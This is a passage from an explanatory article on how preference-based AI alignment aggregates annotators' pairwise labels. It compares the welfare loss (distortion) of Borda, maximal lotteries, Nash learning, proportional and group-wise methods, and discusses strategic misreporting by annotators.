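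The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A utility gap of 0.1 moves the chance of choosing an option 12 percentage points away from 50%. A gap ten times as large moves it 49 points, only four times as far. Weak preferences therefore have too much influence for their size. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises for any error model in which the chance of choosing an option is not linear in the utility gap.

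### How much welfare a rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a rule's distortion to measure how much welfare it can lose. Distortion is the highest average utility that any option offers, divided by the average utility that the rule achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A rule with a distortion of 1 loses nothing, while a rule with a distortion of 2 can leave people with half the average utility that was possible.

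To find the best that any rule can do, they use a population like the first one above, but with many more options. Suppose 99 are like B and one is like A. Every pair splits evenly, so the labels don't show which option is A, and a rule can do no better than pick at random. It finds A one time in a hundred and otherwise gets an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.20.

As the majority's preference gets weaker and the number of options grows, the loss approaches

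k = (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½).

The numerator is the logistic curve's steepest slope, and the denominator is its average slope between utility gaps of 0 and 1. When each person gives only one label, no rule can guarantee a distortion below k, even with unlimited labels.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda winner, which a pooled model ranks first when each option has a free utility, has a distortion of at most k². With three or more options, its distortion is always greater than k, and for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable loss.

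| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 (%) | Unavoidable distortion, k | Upper limit for the Borda winner, k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss increases as people become more consistent, because in this model inconsistent choices are the only sign that someone's preference is weak. If people always chose the option they preferred, someone who barely cared would give the same labels as someone who cared a great deal. A method that removed all the noise from the labels would therefore also remove the information about how strong people's preferences are.

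Hesitation is only a useful sign if people really do make fewer errors when they care more.

The Borda winner's limit also doesn't apply when developers penalise a language model for drifting from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their construction works like this example with β = 5, in which nearly all comparisons involve option C:

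| | 97% of people | 3% of people | Average utility | Wins against C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

The pooled model ranks B above A because B does slightly better against C and the labels rarely compare A with B directly. This does no harm if the system can choose C. But if the original language model almost never produces C, the penalty leaves only A and B to choose from, and training favours B. People then get less than a sixth of the utility they would get from A. In a similar example with β = 10, utility can be lower by a factor of about 500.

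All of these are worst cases that the researchers constructed, so they don't show how much welfare a typical system loses.

### What a second answer from the same person adds

Some people would judge an outcome by more than its average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, is higher for the first response (for two people, 2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). A developer who wants to avoid polarising responses might prefer Nash welfare to the average.

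One comparison per person can't support such a choice. The labels split evenly if everyone is indifferent between A and B, but also if half the people strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. Halpern and colleagues report that this problem remains even when every person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

Asking the same question again shows who is indifferent and who has a strong preference, just as it helps to tell slips from firm views. About half of indifferent people would change their answer, but hardly anyone with a strong preference would.

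Asking each person the same question twice is not always enough to find the option with the higher average utility. In both of the populations with β = 5, 31% of people would choose A twice and 31% would choose B twice. Asking a third time would distinguish the two populations, because 24% of the first would choose A all three times and 19% would choose B all three times, while in the second these figures are reversed.

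Asking a person different questions can be more informative than repeating the same one, because the person's weights affect every answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to work out a population's full distribution of preferences if utilities are weighted sums of features and some other structural conditions hold. A developer could then optimise average utility, Nash welfare or any other measure based on people's utilities. Asking people to pick the best of three options can also provide nearly complete information under suitable conditions.

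Developers should therefore ask each person more than one question and record which answers came from the same person. A random code for each annotator is enough to link the answers without names. On a fixed budget, asking each person more questions means hearing from fewer people, and a long list of linked answers may make someone easier to identify.

The developers also have to use the codes. Gölz and colleagues show that Borda, maximal lotteries and many other common rules can't guarantee a distortion below k, however many comparisons each person makes, because these rules ignore who gave each label. If developers had many answers from each person on every pair, they could estimate each person's utilities separately and choose the option with the highest average utility.

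### Randomised winners and Nash learning

A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option, or mix of options, would win more than half of its comparisons against the pick. If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. Otherwise it spreads the probability over several options. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The lottery then picks A 33% of the time, B 44% and C 22%.

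Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of a maximal lottery is never more than k, so no rule can offer a better guarantee from one label per person. The proof uses the two slopes that define k. For any options x and y, the share of people who prefer x to y satisfies

p(x, y) − ½ ≤ (β/4) × (average utility of x) − (σ(β) − ½) × (average utility of y).

Now let x be the lottery's choice and y the option with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side is at least zero, and so is the right. Rearranging shows that the best option's average utility is at most k times the lottery's. The proof for the Borda winner uses this inequality twice, so its limit is k².

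Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. It uses a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer, instead of giving each response a score. The language model then trains against responses from its current or earlier versions until no alternative would beat it on average. This guarantee still holds when developers penalise drift from the original model, but only against models that have drifted no further. It also doesn't depend on which pairs people compared. In the example with C, a maximal lottery restricted to A and B would choose A, because 71% of the labels on that pair favour it.

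This method is more complicated to train than a model with one score per response. Adding exact copies of an option makes no difference to a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can change it, however similar they are. Moving an option up in some people's rankings can also lower its probability of being chosen. The method also does little for minorities. If A and B are the only options and 51% of people prefer A, the lottery always chooses A.

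### Influence in proportion to group size

The simplest way to give a minority its full share is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 30% minority then wins 30% of the disputes, and nobody has a reason to lie, because a lie could only worsen the result for them if they were picked. A system with a model for each person could do this by drawing one model at random. Feffer and colleagues describe the usual objections that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen. They also doubt that people would accept it for a decision as serious as how a car should behave in a fatal accident.

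Random dictatorship isn't possible with pooled labels, because populations with different first choices can produce the same win rates on every pair. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approximation. It defines a group as everyone with the same first choice, and uses the win rates to find an upper limit on the group's size. If an option wins only 40% of comparisons against some rival, at most 40% of people can rank it first. Each option's limit is therefore its lowest win rate against any other option, and the method chooses options with probabilities proportional to these limits.

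In the earlier example with 100 people, sixty ranked the options A, B, C and forty ranked them B, C, A. The limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the method chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the share of people who put each option first. The Borda rule always chooses B, and a maximal lottery always chooses A.

The approximation can also be poor. If half the people rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, as in the earlier example of evenly split pairs, all three limits are 0.5. The method gives each option a one-third chance, although nobody ranks B first. A and C each get two thirds of their proportional share, which is one half. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pairwise shares can guarantee a group more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of options. For three options, that limit is two thirds, which is what A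 and C get here.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, using 100,000 simulated comparisons in each run. The table shows how often people preferred the recommended film to one chosen at random. For each group, they also divided the probability that its favourite film is recommended by the group's share of the population, and the table shows the smallest of these ratios.

| Method | Preferred to a random film (%) | Smallest ratio of probability to group size |
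|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model (Borda winner) | 77.8 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1 | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9 | 0.49 |

The proportional method gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional chance, while the other two gave some favourites no chance, but people liked its recommendations much less often. Kim and colleagues add a setting that shifts probability towards the options with the highest limits, which raises the win rate to 77.8% but leaves at least one group's favourite with no chance. They also prove that no method can both guarantee every group some fraction of its share and always choose an option that beats all the others.

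The trade-off was smaller in tests with a three-billion-parameter language model. On prompts where simulated users preferred different styles of writing, the proportional method won 84.0% of comparisons with the original model and had a smallest ratio of 0.50, while direct preference optimisation won 84.8% and had a smallest ratio of 0.38. An AI model both supplied the comparisons and classified the responses, so these results are less certain than those for films.

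The method also considers only people's first choices. If 30% of people favour an option that everyone else finds terrible, that option can still have a 30% chance of being chosen. That may be acceptable for choosing films, but it is harder to defend for deciding who receives a kidney.

### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot can give different users different responses. Suppose there are two responses and two equally large groups, and each group likes a different response. If users get a utility of 1 from the response they like and 0 from the other, giving everyone the same response yields an average utility of 0.5, while a system that knows each user's group can achieve 1.

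*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this idea with only one comparison per person. Developers must choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Separate training for each group would work if the groups didn't overlap, but a user who is both a parent and over 60 can receive only one response. Splitting people by every combination of groups would leave too little data for each combination.

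The method keeps a separate set of probabilities for each group. For each user, it mixes the probabilities of all the groups they belong to, then updates those groups' probabilities after each comparison. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most k, and it approaches 1 if the group's members share a favourite response that the system is allowed to choose. Smaller groups require more data overall, so developers need ten times as many comparisons in total to reach the same accuracy for a group that makes up 5% of users as for one that makes up half.

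The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, gender and knowledge of coffee. They simulated one error-free comparison per person from the ratings, then used other people's ratings to measure welfare. They repeated the test with ratings from a language model, which played different types of reader and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

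| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Method with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, the two methods that treated everyone alike raised average welfare but left the worst-off group worse off than a random choice of coffee would have. The losses were still far below the theoretical worst case, which has no limit when people answer without errors. With some error added (β = 4), the figures for coffee were 1.09 with groups and 1.27 for Nash learning.

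Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, so the method might help less with other groupings. It is also of little use when a single decision affects everybody, such as which patient a hospital gives a kidney to, because that decision can't vary with who is asking.

### Discouraging strategic labels

A system can also limit what people gain from lying, for example by taking the median of each weight instead of averaging people's weight vectors. Feffer and colleagues find that this removes the incentive to lie in the two-group setting, but only because the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

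Kim and colleagues' proportional method limits but doesn't eliminate what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If a share w of people have the same first choice, they can't raise its probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. For a 30% group the limit is 65%, which is still high, although the figure is often lower in practice. In the film experiment, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points with the standard reward model, 1.2 points with Nash learning, and less than 0.1 points with a version of the proportional method.

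Other researchers design the rules so that honest answers are always a person's best strategy, or train a system to come close to this. An and Du describe the second approach for auctions. During training, the program searches for the false bid that would benefit each bidder most, and a penalty discourages rules that reward such bids. The search can miss profitable false bids, so a system that seems safe in training may fail when real bidders find them. Developers using this approach for ethical labels would face the same risk, and they would first have to specify what each annotator stands to gain, which is much less obvious than in an auction.
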